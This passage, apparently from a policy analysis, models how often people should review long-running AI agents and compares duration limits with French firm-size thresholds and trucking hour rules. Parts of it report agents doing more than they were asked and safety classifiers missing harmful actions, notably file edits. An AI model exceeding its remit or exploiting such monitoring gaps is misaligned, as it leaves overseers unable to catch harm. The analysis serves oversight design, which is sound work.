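Here a half-hour limit leads to more damage than a three-hour limit, although it requires six times as many reviews. A legislature that responded to poor reviews by shortening the limit could make agents more dangerous.

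### Fewer and deeper reviews

A firm can respond by reviewing less often and spending more on each review. If it chooses the best interval for each kind of review, the kind with the lower c(1/q − 1/2) has the lower total cost. A $200 review that catches at least 45% is therefore better than a $50 review that catches 13.6%. If the $200 review catches 80%, its best interval is 5.2 hours and the total cost is $77 an hour, compared with $117 for the $50 review.

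It is uncertain whether money buys that much improvement. Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens with 80 volunteers. The simplest screen described only the next action. The most detailed also showed the user's original instructions, the history of the files involved and a sentence on the action's consequences, for example that an attachment came from data the user had said not to send. Volunteers approved 24% of unsafe requests with the most detailed screen, compared with 55% with the simplest, but their median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. They also approved fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%.

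If the reviewer's time were the only burden, the two screens would score about the same under the formula, because doubling the time cancels out the better detection. But much of the burden of a checkpoint comes from interrupting or waking someone while the agent waits. That part is the same for a quick review and a careful one, which favours careful review.

More time doesn't help with every violation. Some violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and people approved seven of 30 of these whether they saw the fullest screen or a plain log of the same facts. Long runs are likely to contain many such chains.

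Asking users for approval less often doesn't seem to help either. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model screened the 18 actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users blocked 54% of those seven, slightly less than the 60% blocked by people who had to approve every action. The sessions were short, so fatigue may not have had time to affect the results.

Reviews therefore need to change in content as well as frequency. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. The work would be easier to review at the end of a unit than at exactly eight hours, when the agent might be halfway through a repair.

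They also propose breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers find them. That would give a firm its own estimate of q, the number in the formula it is least likely to know. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results to judge staff.

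### Letting automated review count

The other response is to accept review by software. A classifier costs little, doesn't get tired, and is already the usual first reviewer in Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

If software stopped 89% of incidents immediately, people would have to find only the remaining 11%. In the example above, the best interval between perfect human reviews would rise from 3.2 hours to about 9.5 hours. A law that did not account for automated review would require about three times as many human reviews as the risk justified.

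The 89% came from clearly dangerous commands, however, and harder tests give mixed results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic examples of misbehaviour. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version, used tasks in which it was unclear how far the agent's permission extended. It found a significantly higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use, particularly because the classifier did not monitor file edits.

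Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because a model graded the harm and because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Hossain and colleagues tested a different kind of software, which tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that would violate the user's instructions. With one agent, it cut successful attacks from 52 in 120 runs to six, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. The software detected 86% of the violations that built up over several steps when it could monitor all of the agent's activity, but only 64% when it could monitor part of it.

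The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the 11% of dangerous commands that still get through. These are unlikely to be random misses. If a classifier has no access to file edits, it will miss a harmful edit however often it runs, and human review may be the only way to end the harm.

Classifiers also look for danger, but other things can go wrong. The agent that spent over 30 hours reorganising a Cursor customer's code may never have taken a dangerous step. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. Only the user can say whether the work is still what they want, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users often change their minds about what they want as they see results. The researchers expect user review to stay important even as models improve.

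### Who answers for the result

The best-known critique of laws that rely on human review is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan. Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security. This makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame to the people operating them. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Green notes that these people often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

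The same could happen with a duration limit. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records over two days, and the firm shows that an engineer approved its work every eight hours. The firm has obeyed the law, and the engineer looks like the person at fault, even though they may have had 30 other agents to review that night.

There are still strong reasons to keep a person responsible. Software can't pay compensation or be fired, so somebody needs a reason to make sure the checks work. Somebody also needs the authority to stop a run when an alert is ambiguous and stopping is expensive. Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

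But a law could make someone responsible for an agent without requiring them to read everything it does. It could hold a senior manager responsible for deciding what agents may do, which automated checks they run under and how many agents each reviewer handles. The manager can change the conditions that make reviews fail, which the engineer on the night shift usually can't.

Green proposes a similar shift from individual reviewers to institutions. Before a government agency used an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public could examine and reject its case. A firm that wanted to run agents for eight hours at a time could similarly have to show how many problems its reviewers find at the end of a normal shift with their normal number of agents. It could measure this by planting errors, for instance.

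## One limit for agents with different risks

Even if every reviewer caught every problem, a single number of hours would suit some agents much better than others. An agent that can delete customers' records may need a review every few hours, while one that can only spoil its own test data could run for days without one. We can estimate the loss from reviewing an agent too often or too rarely by using the formula for the best interval between reviews, √(2c/λh). As before, c is the cost of a review, λ the hazard rate per hour, and h the harm an incident does each hour until a review ends it.

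### Two agents under an eight-hour limit

As an invented example, suppose a review costs $50 for either of two agents. The live agent works on customers' systems and can do serious harm outside the company, so λh is $10. The confined agent works in an isolated test environment and can do little except waste computing time, so λh is one cent. The best interval between reviews is 3.2 hours for the live agent and 100 hours for the confined one. The table shows the cost of reviews plus expected damage per hour of work.

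| Hours between reviews | Live agent | Confined agent | Average if 99% of agents are confined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | $31.62 | $15.64 | $15.80 |
| 8 | $46.25 | $6.29 | $6.69 |
| 30 | $151.67 | $1.82 | $3.32 |
| 100 | $500.50 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Best interval for each agent | $31.62 | $1.00 | $1.31 |

For the live agent, reviewing every eight hours costs about $14.60 an hour more than the minimum because the interval is under-inclusive. For the confined agent, the same interval is over-inclusive and costs about $5.30 an hour more than the minimum, nearly all of it spent reviewing an agent that can hardly hurt anyone.

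The error is larger for a live agent, but the total depends on how many agents of each kind there are. If 99% are confined, reviewing them too often (over-inclusion) accounts for about 97% of the waste from the eight-hour interval. Even a review every 100 hours would then waste less on average than one every eight. Eight hours is the best single interval only if roughly one agent in six is live.

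With 99% of agents confined, the best single interval is about 30 hours. A regulator who chose it would minimise the average cost but review the dangerous agents far too rarely, with expected damage of $150 an hour from each. The average also counts a dollar a company saves on reviews the same as a dollar its customers lose. A legislature that wanted to protect customers might reasonably give their losses more weight, which would shorten the interval.

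### Companies that would review sooner anyway

A duration limit is a maximum, so a company may review more often than the law requires. If the company running the live agent had to pay for all the harm, it would review every 3.2 hours under an eight-hour limit, a thirty-hour limit or no limit. Under-inclusion therefore matters only where operators don't bear the harm themselves. Operators can't correct over-inclusion this way, because the company running the confined agent can't choose a longer interval than the law allows.

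A company that pays for a share s of the harm will choose a review interval of T*/√s. An eight-hour limit changes how often the company reviews its live agent only if it pays for less than about 16% of the harm. A company that pays for 1% would wait about 32 hours, so a 30-hour limit would barely change how often it reviews that agent. But the same limit would more than triple reviews of the 99 confined agents that accompany each live one. On these numbers, the 30-hour limit is better than no limit only if companies would otherwise leave their live agents unreviewed for more than about 46 hours.

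### How many categories the law needs

Separate limits for live and confined agents would reduce both errors. How much they save depends on how costly it is to be slightly wrong, which the formula also answers. If the actual interval is k times the best one, then:

Cost ÷ lowest possible cost = (k + 1/k) ÷ 2

An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the cost by 25%, while one ten times too long or too short makes it about five times as high. Because moderate errors add little to the cost, a law doesn't need to match every agent exactly.

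Suppose the riskiest agents are a thousand times as risky as the least risky, and the law divides this range into categories that each span the same ratio of risks. It sets the limit for each category to suit an agent in the middle of that category.

| Number of categories | Largest extra cost for any agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 190% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 9% |

Most of the gain comes from adding the second and third categories. Each further category saves little, but the company and the regulator still have to decide which side of another boundary an agent falls on. The table assumes they classify every agent correctly. A live agent misclassified as confined would run for 100 hours without review.

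### Who bothers to learn the category

*A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (Kaplow, 1995) examines when laws should make finer distinctions. Conduct that looks similar can differ in how harmful it is, and people have to spend money to find out which kind theirs is. A simple law can impose one penalty based on the average harm. A complex law sets a penalty for each kind, but this improves people's decisions only if they find out which penalty applies to them.

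Suppose an unreviewed overnight run does $100 of expected harm if the agent can reach outside systems and $10 if it can't, and that half of all agents can. A simple law charges companies $55 for every such run. A complex law charges $100 or $10, but a company has to spend $15 a run on testing whether its agent's environment is really sealed. Companies then fall into three groups:

- If the run is worth less than $40, the company neither tests nor runs the agent.
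- If it is worth between $40 and $70, the company tests, and runs the agent only if the environment is sealed.
- If it is worth more than $70, the company runs the agent without testing and risks the higher charge.

Only companies in the middle group learn anything from the finer law. They gain at most $7.50 a run, when the run is worth $55. If the test cost more than $22.50 a run, no company would pay for it, and all would behave as they did under the simple law. But one test of an environment could serve hundreds of runs, and a vendor could test a standard environment once for all its customers. The test might then cost a few cents a run, and many more companies would learn the result.

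Compliance costs are hard to interpret under this model. Kaplow points out that high spending on learning a complex law can mean that many people make decisions that depend on its details, so simplifying the law to save money could be a mistake. Low spending may mean that hardly anyone has bothered to learn the details. A legislature that heard complaints about the cost of classifying agents would need to ask whether the classifications were changing what companies did.

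A company can skip testing for its agent's risk category when the result wouldn't affect its decision. A regulator doesn't know which companies' decisions depend on the result, so it may have to classify every agent it investigates, including those whose owners would have done the same thing in any category. If it classifies them carelessly, companies have little reason to learn their agents' categories beforehand, and a law with a separate limit for each category works much like one with a single limit.

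Having companies report their own categories would help, since they know their systems better than a regulator does. Kaplow finds that self-reporting tends to be efficient in such cases, but some companies will pay for a test only to decide what to report, and will then run their agents as they would have anyway.

Separate limits also give each group of companies something to lobby for. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, modelled a lawmaker who depends on regulated parties for information and believes what they say. When each activity has its own rule, the people engaged in it lobby for a lax one, because they bear the full cost of taking care but get little of the benefit. When one rule covers every activity, anyone who weakens it also faces more carelessness from everyone else, so lobbying is milder and people spend less on it. With a single speed limit,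 for example, truckers and doctors can't each argue for a faster one.

The advantage of a single rule shrinks as the cost of care varies more between activities. Mahoney and Sanchirico also find that specific rules help most where the general rule is too strict, although politicians usually propose them to be tougher. The confined agent is an example, because an eight-hour limit is too strict for it.

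The argument for a single rule depends on companies being harmed by each other's carelessness. But a company that sells coding agents may lose very little when a rival's agent damages a hospital's records. It could therefore lobby against a general limit almost as hard as against one that applied only to its own products.

### Strict and flexible limits on doctors' hours

No one has run an experiment comparing a fixed limit on agents with a flexible one. The closest evidence concerns medical residents, doctors who are training in a specialty while working in hospitals. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which oversees their training in the United States, limited them to 80 hours a week in 2003 and capped single shifts at 24 hours, plus four more hours to hand over patients. In 2011 it reduced the maximum shift for interns, who are first-year residents, to 16 hours.

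Two large trials compared the existing duty-hour rules with more flexible ones. The FIRST trial, reported in *National cluster-randomized trial of duty-hour flexibility in surgical training* (Bilimoria, Chung and Hedges, 2016), randomly assigned 118 surgical training programmes to one or the other. A year later, the iCOMPARE trial did the same with 63 internal medicine programmes.

In *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, Shea, Silber and colleagues (2018) describe which limits iCOMPARE lifted. Flexible programmes no longer had to follow the caps on shift length or the minimum rest between shifts, but they still had to keep to 80 hours a week, a weekly day off and at most one night on call in three, all averaged over four weeks. Programme directors could therefore use their own judgement about each shift within these limits. A comparable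 law for agents might cap the unreviewed hours in a week and let companies decide when to review.

iCOMPARE assigned each programme a policy, and the programme's director then drew up the schedules. Some directors may have changed their schedules very little. This makes the trial a weak test of how long shifts affect doctors, but a good test of a change in the law, because a lawmaker can also change only the rule, and people then decide how to respond.

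iCOMPARE was a non-inferiority trial. The researchers decided in advance how much worse the flexible programmes could do and still count as acceptable, then checked whether the data ruled out anything beyond that margin. The main measure was the share of patients who died within 30 days, and the margin was one percentage point. Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Safety Outcomes Under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, found that deaths fell from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard programmes and from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible ones. The upper limit for the difference between these changes was 0.93 points, so the flexible rules passed, but only just.

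The trial can't exclude an increase of 0.93 points, which would mean about nine more deaths for every thousand patients. The flexible programmes also failed to meet the criterion for readmissions within 30 days and for unusually long hospital stays. The data therefore couldn't rule out worse results on these measures, though they didn't show that the results were worse.

A companion study followed 398 interns for two weeks. Those in flexible programmes slept an average of 6.85 hours a day, compared with 7.03 in standard programmes, a difference of about ten minutes. The flexible rules met the criteria for sleep and sleepiness but not for alertness. On the alertness test, the data were consistent with up to 1.6 more lapses of attention, which exceeded the margin of one.

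In *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025) reviewed 108 studies, including eight randomised trials. They count FIRST among the trials that found no link between shorter shifts and complications. Residents in FIRST were less satisfied with their rest under the flexible rules, but their morale did not differ significantly. Shorter shifts made no significant difference to deaths across the trials that measured them.

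Daitch and colleagues pooled studies of shifts of 16 hours or less, most of them observational, and found 16% lower odds of death. But their data were unadjusted, and hospitals may have improved for other reasons while the rules were changing. When the reviewers left out studies covering more than five years, the overall link between shorter shifts and fewer deaths disappeared outside surgery.

The limits may have protected the doctors more than their patients. One study in the review found that after the 2011 rules, first-year residents had 24% fewer car crashes and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp instruments. A trial that measured only patients' deaths would not have detected this benefit.

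The council later withdrew the 16-hour limit. Daitch and colleagues attribute the withdrawal to evidence that the limit disrupted teams, increased handovers and made scheduling too rigid. According to PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the current approach allows flexibility within the 80-hour week.

### What the trials can tell a lawmaker about agents

Doctors' hours have limits because people get tired. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes an analysis of 60 studies in which performance on a wide range of tests fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours without sleep. Agents don't need sleep, so a trial with tired interns can't show how many hours would be safe for an agent. Handovers also differ, because a doctor who goes home takes some knowledge of the patient with them, while an agent can continue after a checkpoint with all its notes.

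The trials are more useful for choosing the legal form. Good laboratory evidence showed that tiredness impairs doctors, yet the strict limits gave interns only about ten more minutes of sleep, and shorter shifts led to more handovers. A limit on agents could also be well justified and still achieve little if companies respond in ways that cancel out the benefit. The only way to find out is to measure the results of the rule.

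These trials offer little support for replacing every numerical limit with an open standard. The flexible programmes still worked under an 80-hour cap, and nobody tested what directors would have done without one. In iCOMPARE, 63 of the 179 eligible programmes volunteered, and their directors may have been better than average at using the extra freedom.

The form of a limit can determine whether anyone can test it. The council could waive its own rules for the trials, but iCOMPARE had to exclude all 54 programmes in New York because that state had written its limits into law. A legislature that set a duration limit for agents could avoid this problem by authorising a regulator to suspend the limit for a randomly chosen group of companies.

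### The case for a crude limit

A good standard would lead companies to review the live agent every 3.2 hours and the confined agent every 100 hours. This would require companies and courts to estimate each agent's risks reasonably well. If they misjudged every agent's risk by a factor of 24, in either direction, the average cost would be about the same as under the single 30-hour interval. If they were wrong by a factor of about 100, the average cost would be no lower than under an eight-hour interval.

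Errors that large are possible because OpenAI's safeguards made a difference of more than a hundredfold in its later tests, and a court might not know which safeguards were working on a particular night. The comparison also leaves out legal fees and the excessive caution that an uncertain standard can cause. Kaplow gives the example of medicine, where the threat of malpractice suits may lead doctors to practise too defensively.

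People can prepare for errors if they know where the errors will occur. The company with the confined agent knows it must review the agent every eight hours. If it schedules reviews for when an engineer is already at work, and this cuts the cost of each review from $50 to $10, its total cost falls from $6.29 an hour to $1.29. A customer who knows that the law allows eight unreviewed hours can refuse to give the agent access to anything it could destroy in less time. The company and the customer can't plan as well around a judgement that a court has yet to make.

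*The Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, a chapter by the legal scholar Richard Epstein, makes a broader case for simple rules. It argues that traditional rules of thumb often handle people's limited knowledge and self-interest better than administrative experts do, since officials have these limits too. But Epstein's claim is about private disputes, where the people involved usually know that they have been harmed, while someone whose data an agent has copied may never find out.

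A fixed number also removes less uncertainty than it seems to. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* (Muchmore, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about the law from uncertainty about the facts and about how the law applies to them. Muchmore considers legal uncertainty less of a problem than people usually think, because the other two kinds are so common in daily life. A company can know that its limit is eight hours and still be unsure whether its agent is properly isolated or whether two runs count as linked.

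A crude limit is easiest to defend when the people who bear its errors can adapt to them. In the two-agent example, an eight-hour interval costs twice as much on average as a 30-hour one, but companies bear most of the waste, and they can make their reviews cheaper. The 30-hour interval saves those companies money but raises the expected damage from each live agent from $40 an hour to $150, much of it to outsiders who never agreed to the risk. A legislature that could set only one interval would therefore have a good reason to choose a shorter one than the average cost suggests.

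## How firms respond to a threshold

A shorter interval protects outsiders only if firms respond to it by reviewing their agents' work more often. They could instead change whatever puts them over the limit, and they have the most reason to do so when they are close to it. Under an eight-hour limit, a run of 8 hours and 1 minute is hardly more dangerous than one of 7 hours and 59 minutes, but only the longer run needs a checkpoint, which may mean waking an engineer.

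*The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) calls a legal relationship "smooth" if a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch, and "bumpy" if a tiny change in the input can produce a large change in the output, as with an ordinary light switch. Kolber, a legal scholar, accepts that the law has to draw difficult lines but argues that crossing one need not have such large effects. A court could give someone whose conduct was barely criminal a correspondingly light sentence.

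### What a pile-up of cases shows

Suppose a job needs more time than the eight-hour limit allows. The firm can pay $200 for a night-time review and let the agent continue, or it can shorten the job to eight hours and lose $50 of value for each hour cut. It will shorten any job that would have taken less than 12 hours, because losing four hours of work costs as much as the review. If 100 jobs would otherwise have ended in each hour between the eighth and the twelfth, about 400 runs will now end just before the limit, and none will end in the four hours after it.

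Economists call this excess of cases on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching", and they use it to estimate how much people will give up to stay there. An economist who saw the four-hour gap and knew that an hour of work was worth $50 could infer that a review cost $200, even if no firm disclosed the figure. If firms had engineers on duty and a review cost only $20, the gap would shrink to 24 minutes. Cheaper reviews would therefore reduce avoidance without any change in the limit.

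Some runs would end at eight hours even without a law, because of time-outs such as Amazon's, so a cluster there doesn't prove avoidance. To test for avoidance, a regulator would need to compare the cluster with records from before the limit or from a country without one.

A law could remove the reason for bunching by charging the firm $40 for each unreviewed hour after the eighth instead of requiring a checkpoint. Cutting an hour of work would then save the firm $40 but lose it $50, so no firm would cut a job short. But on jobs of up to 13 hours, firms would pay the charge rather than $200 for a review, so more work would go unreviewed.

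Kolber (2020), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, recommends smoothing partly because it makes the law less vulnerable to mistakes about where to draw a line. This makes smoothing attractive for limits on agents, since nobody knows whether eight hours is the right number. However, a checkpoint is hard to smooth, because a person has either looked at the work or not. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, observes that criminal law has many abrupt lines, even though fairness and proportionality seem to favour smooth relationships.

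### French firms with 49 employees

A French company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. An unusually large number of companies report 49 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this pattern to estimate what the duties cost.

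In their model, the best size for a firm depends on its manager's ability. A manager of ability α with n employees produces α × f(n), where each extra employee adds less than the one before. Every employee costs a wage w. Once the firm has more than 49 employees, each of them costs τ times the wage, and the firm also pays a fixed cost F. One manager, with ability αᵣ, is indifferent between staying at 49 and growing to a larger size nᵣ:

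αᵣf(49) − 49w = αᵣf(nᵣ) − τwnᵣ − F

The left side is the profit from staying small, and the right side is the profit from growing and accepting the duties. Managers slightly less able than this one keep their firms at 49 employees, although they would hire more without the duties. More able managers grow their firms to nᵣ or beyond.

On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the number of firms normally falls with size in a straight line. Among French manufacturers in 2000, there was a bulge just below 50 employees and a shortage from 50 to about 59. After that, the line continued at the same slope but lower. The bulge and shortage reflect how much costs jump at the threshold, while the drop in the line reflects the continuing cost per employee. American data show no bulge at 50.

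Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The figure depends heavily on how fast returns fall as a firm grows, and other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 0.7% to 5.9%. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. They found signs that firms avoided crossing the threshold. Annual hours per employee were about 3.6% higher just below 50 employees, and 12% of firms stayed at exactly 49 for two years running, compared with 4% at 47. ITIF (2021), an American think tank, summarises a related study that found less innovation among firms just below the threshold.

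Much of the bulge may come from firms under-reporting their size. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, point out that employers themselves declare the sizes in the tax data. When they recalculated each firm's size from social security records, which list individual employees, the peak at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than the records showed rose from about 50% to 70% near the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce.

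Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting could explain much, because France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009 and employers who lied risked heavy fines and prison. They also found a drop at 50 in social security data, though a less clear one. But Askenazy and colleagues show that the number of employees a firm reported on its tax return did not generally affect its tax, so officials had little reason to check it.

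The false number was still useful to firms, because unions and employees could see a firm's declared size but not the records needed to calculate its legal size. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size reached 50, but not when the actual size did. Firms that declared 49 employees also grew about as fast as firms just above the threshold, so Askenazy and colleagues think the threshold may do less damage than the GDP estimate suggests. By then, supporters of a 2019 law that softened such thresholds had already used estimates of this kind to justify it.

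Bunching also measures what a duty costs a firm, which may differ from what it costs society. Firms that declared at least 50 employees made about €1,100 a year less profit per employee than firms just below that threshold. Most of the difference came from works councils and profit-sharing, so staff received much of the money. Similarly, a $200 review costs the firm money but leaves society better off if it prevents $300 of harm to customers.

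The French dispute suggests that regulators of AI agents should not rely on firms' own records. If firms' logs showed thousands of runs ending at 7 hours and 59 minutes, a regulator would need another source, such as the hosting company's bills, to know whether the agents had stopped then.

### Truck drivers with less time

American truck drivers may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. Limits on their hours date from the 1930s. Since then, drivers, employers and customers have evaded the limits when the rules got in the way of making money, according to *‘Data Driven’ Review*, a review of a book about surveillance in trucking.

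On 18 December 2017, regulators began to require nearly all trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which is harder to falsify than a paper log. They raised the penalties for driving without one on 1 April 2018. The government had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. The limit on driving hours stayed the same, so the mandate is a test of what happens when a limit that people evaded becomes harder to evade.

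Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, compared small carriers with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier. Changes in weather or freight demand should affect both groups, while the mandate should affect mainly the small carriers, so the difference between the two groups' changes estimates the mandate's effect. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all crashes serious enough for federal records between January 2017 and September 2018.

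Drivers complied much better with the limit on hours after monitoring devices became mandatory. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

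*Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019), by the same researchers, gives the raw figures for independent owner-operators. Inspectors found intentional hours violations in 10.6% of inspections before the mandate, 8.0% in its first months and 6.0% after penalties rose. Unsafe-driving violations rose about 43%, from 248 a week to 356, compared with 6.5% for large carriers. Weekly accidents rose 11.6%, while large carriers' accidents fell slightly.

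Scott and colleagues explain this as offence displacement, a criminology term for when closer monitoring of one offence leads people to commit another. Most of these drivers earn more when they deliver more. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, at 60 miles an hour, would have to average about 65 to cover the same distance in 11 hours.

The evidence that crashes did not fall is stronger than the evidence that they rose. The researchers allowed for changes in freight volume and the number of inspections, but their data end five months after strict enforcement began. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* reports an industry analyst's finding that speeding violations fell dramatically in the eight months after April 2018, compared with the eight months before. Both findings could be true, because the analyst counted the whole industry, including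 large carriers, and the mandate was already in force for more than three of the earlier months. The analyst did not dispute the findings on crashes.

Some carriers have also found ways to falsify the electronic record. A study by an alliance of vehicle inspectors found that carriers cited for tampering had a crash rate nearly 56% higher than other carriers (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate*). The difference may be partly because carriers that tamper with logs take other risks too. In November 2026, the American regulator removed 133 devices from its register (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Cracking down on fraud*). The removals may not end the tampering, because dozens of registered devices may run on the same software (Wilkens, 2026, *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps*).

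### How firms could respond to a limit on agents

A duration limit would restrict how long an agent runs but not what it does in that time. A firm that wanted a 12-hour job done in eight could let the agent skip tests, or give it wider permissions so that it doesn't have to wait for anyone. Both would make each hour more dangerous, as speeding does for a truck. Unlike a truck driver paid by the mile, however, an agent has no earnings at stake, so any pressure to hurry comes from the firm's instructions.

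Most of the ways a firm might respond can be either good or bad:

| Response | What lawmakers want | What defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ending runs just before the limit | The agent stops at a sensible point, and someone reads the work before anyone relies on it. | A new run carries on from the unread work. |
| Dividing a task among sub-agents or linked runs | Each part is small enough for a person to check, and someone checks it. | Nobody checks the parts or how they fit together. |
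| Relabelling actions | The firm corrects a count that treated reading a file like making a payment. | The same payments continue under a name that doesn't count. |
| Finishing sooner | The firm drops work that nobody needs. | The firm drops tests or loosens permissions. |
| Shortening reviews | A quick look is enough because the work is trivial and easy to undo. | Someone approves important work without reading it. |

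Suppose the limit is eight hours and a retailer's agent takes ten to update a catalogue. The retailer could split the job into two five-hour runs, one in the afternoon and one overnight, and have an employee check the first before going home. It could also start the runs back to back in the evening with no check between them. The limit leads to a useful review in the first case but changes only the log in the second. Each run is well under eight hours either way, so a regulator looking for runs of suspicious length would find nothing wrong.

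A review done only for form may be worse than breaking the rule. A signature gives the agent another eight hours and leaves a record suggesting that a person was in control. French law has a mild version of this problem. If nobody stands for election to a works council, the employer can meet its duty by sending the authorities a report that says so.

### Legal replies and what they cost

The most direct response to splitting is to count related runs together. France has faced the same problem with companies, since an owner could divide a business of 50 people into two firms of 25. Garicano and colleagues found the drop at 50 employees among independent firms too, so splitting cannot explain all of it. But the drop was smaller when they added up the employees in each corporate group, which suggests that some owners had split their businesses. A few of the duties apply to whole groups, mainly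 because of court decisions. Courts would also have to decide which agent runs were related.

A dispute over a numerical threshold can take years to settle if the number is complicated to calculate. Askenazy and colleagues describe a French firm that had no profit-sharing plan in 2005 because, it said, it had fewer than 50 employees. Part-time and temporary staff counted as fractions. For November 2004, the employer's auditor calculated 49.98 employees and the works council's auditor calculated 50.31. Workers went to court in 2009, and France's highest civil court decided in their favour in June 2017. A limit that added up hours across sub-agents and linked runs could lead to equally long disputes over a few minutes of running time.

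Legislators could also add an anti-avoidance clause, which requires courts to disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to escape a checkpoint. Many countries have such clauses in their tax laws. With one, lawmakers don't have to foresee every trick, but courts have to decide why a firm did something, and firms often have several reasons. A firm that ends its overnight runs after 7 hours and 45 minutes may be avoiding review, or its day shift may start then. Honest firms would have to keep evidence of their motives, and they would lose certainty close to the limit, where they need it most. The clause could instead apply to any arrangement that left work unreviewed for more than eight hours, whatever the motive, though courts would still have to decide which pieces of work to count together.

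To prevent empty reviews, the law could, for example, require a reviewer to spend at least 20 minutes, look at every changed file and record a decision. At a firm with 500 reviews a day, 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people. The minimum would also be a new threshold, and many reviews would probably last just over 20 minutes whatever the agent had done. Twenty minutes is too long for a corrected typing error and far too short for a night's work by twenty sub-agents. A duty to carry out a "meaningful" review would suit both cases, but it would be a flexible standard rather than a fixed rule.

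Random audits don't require the law to define avoidance, and a firm can't know in advance which runs an inspector will choose. If the inspector checks only the time of the last review, the limit remains a rule, but the check would miss rushed work and careless approvals. To find those, the inspector has to judge whether the review was good enough, which again means applying a standard. More frequent checks of hours alone could even repeat the problem seen with trucks. Violations among owner-operators levelled off at around 5% to 6% of inspections, which Scott and colleagues attribute to how seldom inspectors stop any one driver. More inspections might reduce that figure yet still leave drivers with a reason to speed.

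These replies turn only part of the limit into a standard. A firm whose agents finish in an hour, and whose staff read the results, can ignore the clauses about linked runs and purpose. Those clauses matter to firms whose agents work through the night or pass tasks to one another. These firms also have the longest unsupervised intervals, so the limit would be least certain in the cases where it is most likely to matter.

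### Gaming a standard

If the law required only adequate oversight, no firm would gain anything by stopping an agent at 7 hours and 59 minutes. Firms would instead try to influence the evidence that regulators and courts use to decide what was adequate.

The cheapest way for a firm to respond is through paperwork. A firm could pay $5,000 for a risk assessment concluding that its agents need review only once a day. Spread over a thousand runs, the assessment costs $5 per run, while a single review might cost $50. An inspector with a hundred firms to visit will probably read the assessment instead of the agents' work, so firms have reason to improve the assessment first. This is the same displacement seen with limits on driving hours, except that firms aim for good documents instead of legal hours. Some documents do lead a firm to find and fix problems, but an inspector can't easily tell these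 from ones a consultant wrote to reach the conclusion the firm wanted.

Firms can also choose their experts. Suppose that one honest expert in four would consider an eight-hour interval adequate for a particular agent. A firm that privately asks five experts has a 76% chance of finding at least one who approves:

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

The court would see one sincere, favourable report and might never learn about the other four. It could require firms to disclose every opinion they had commissioned, or appoint its own expert, but either would make the case slower and more expensive. In the French dispute, two auditors calculated the same legal number for the three months that decided the case. The employer's auditor found fewer than 50 employees in each month, while the works council's auditor found at least 50 in all three. Experts who disagree about what "adequate" means have much more room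 to favour whoever pays them.

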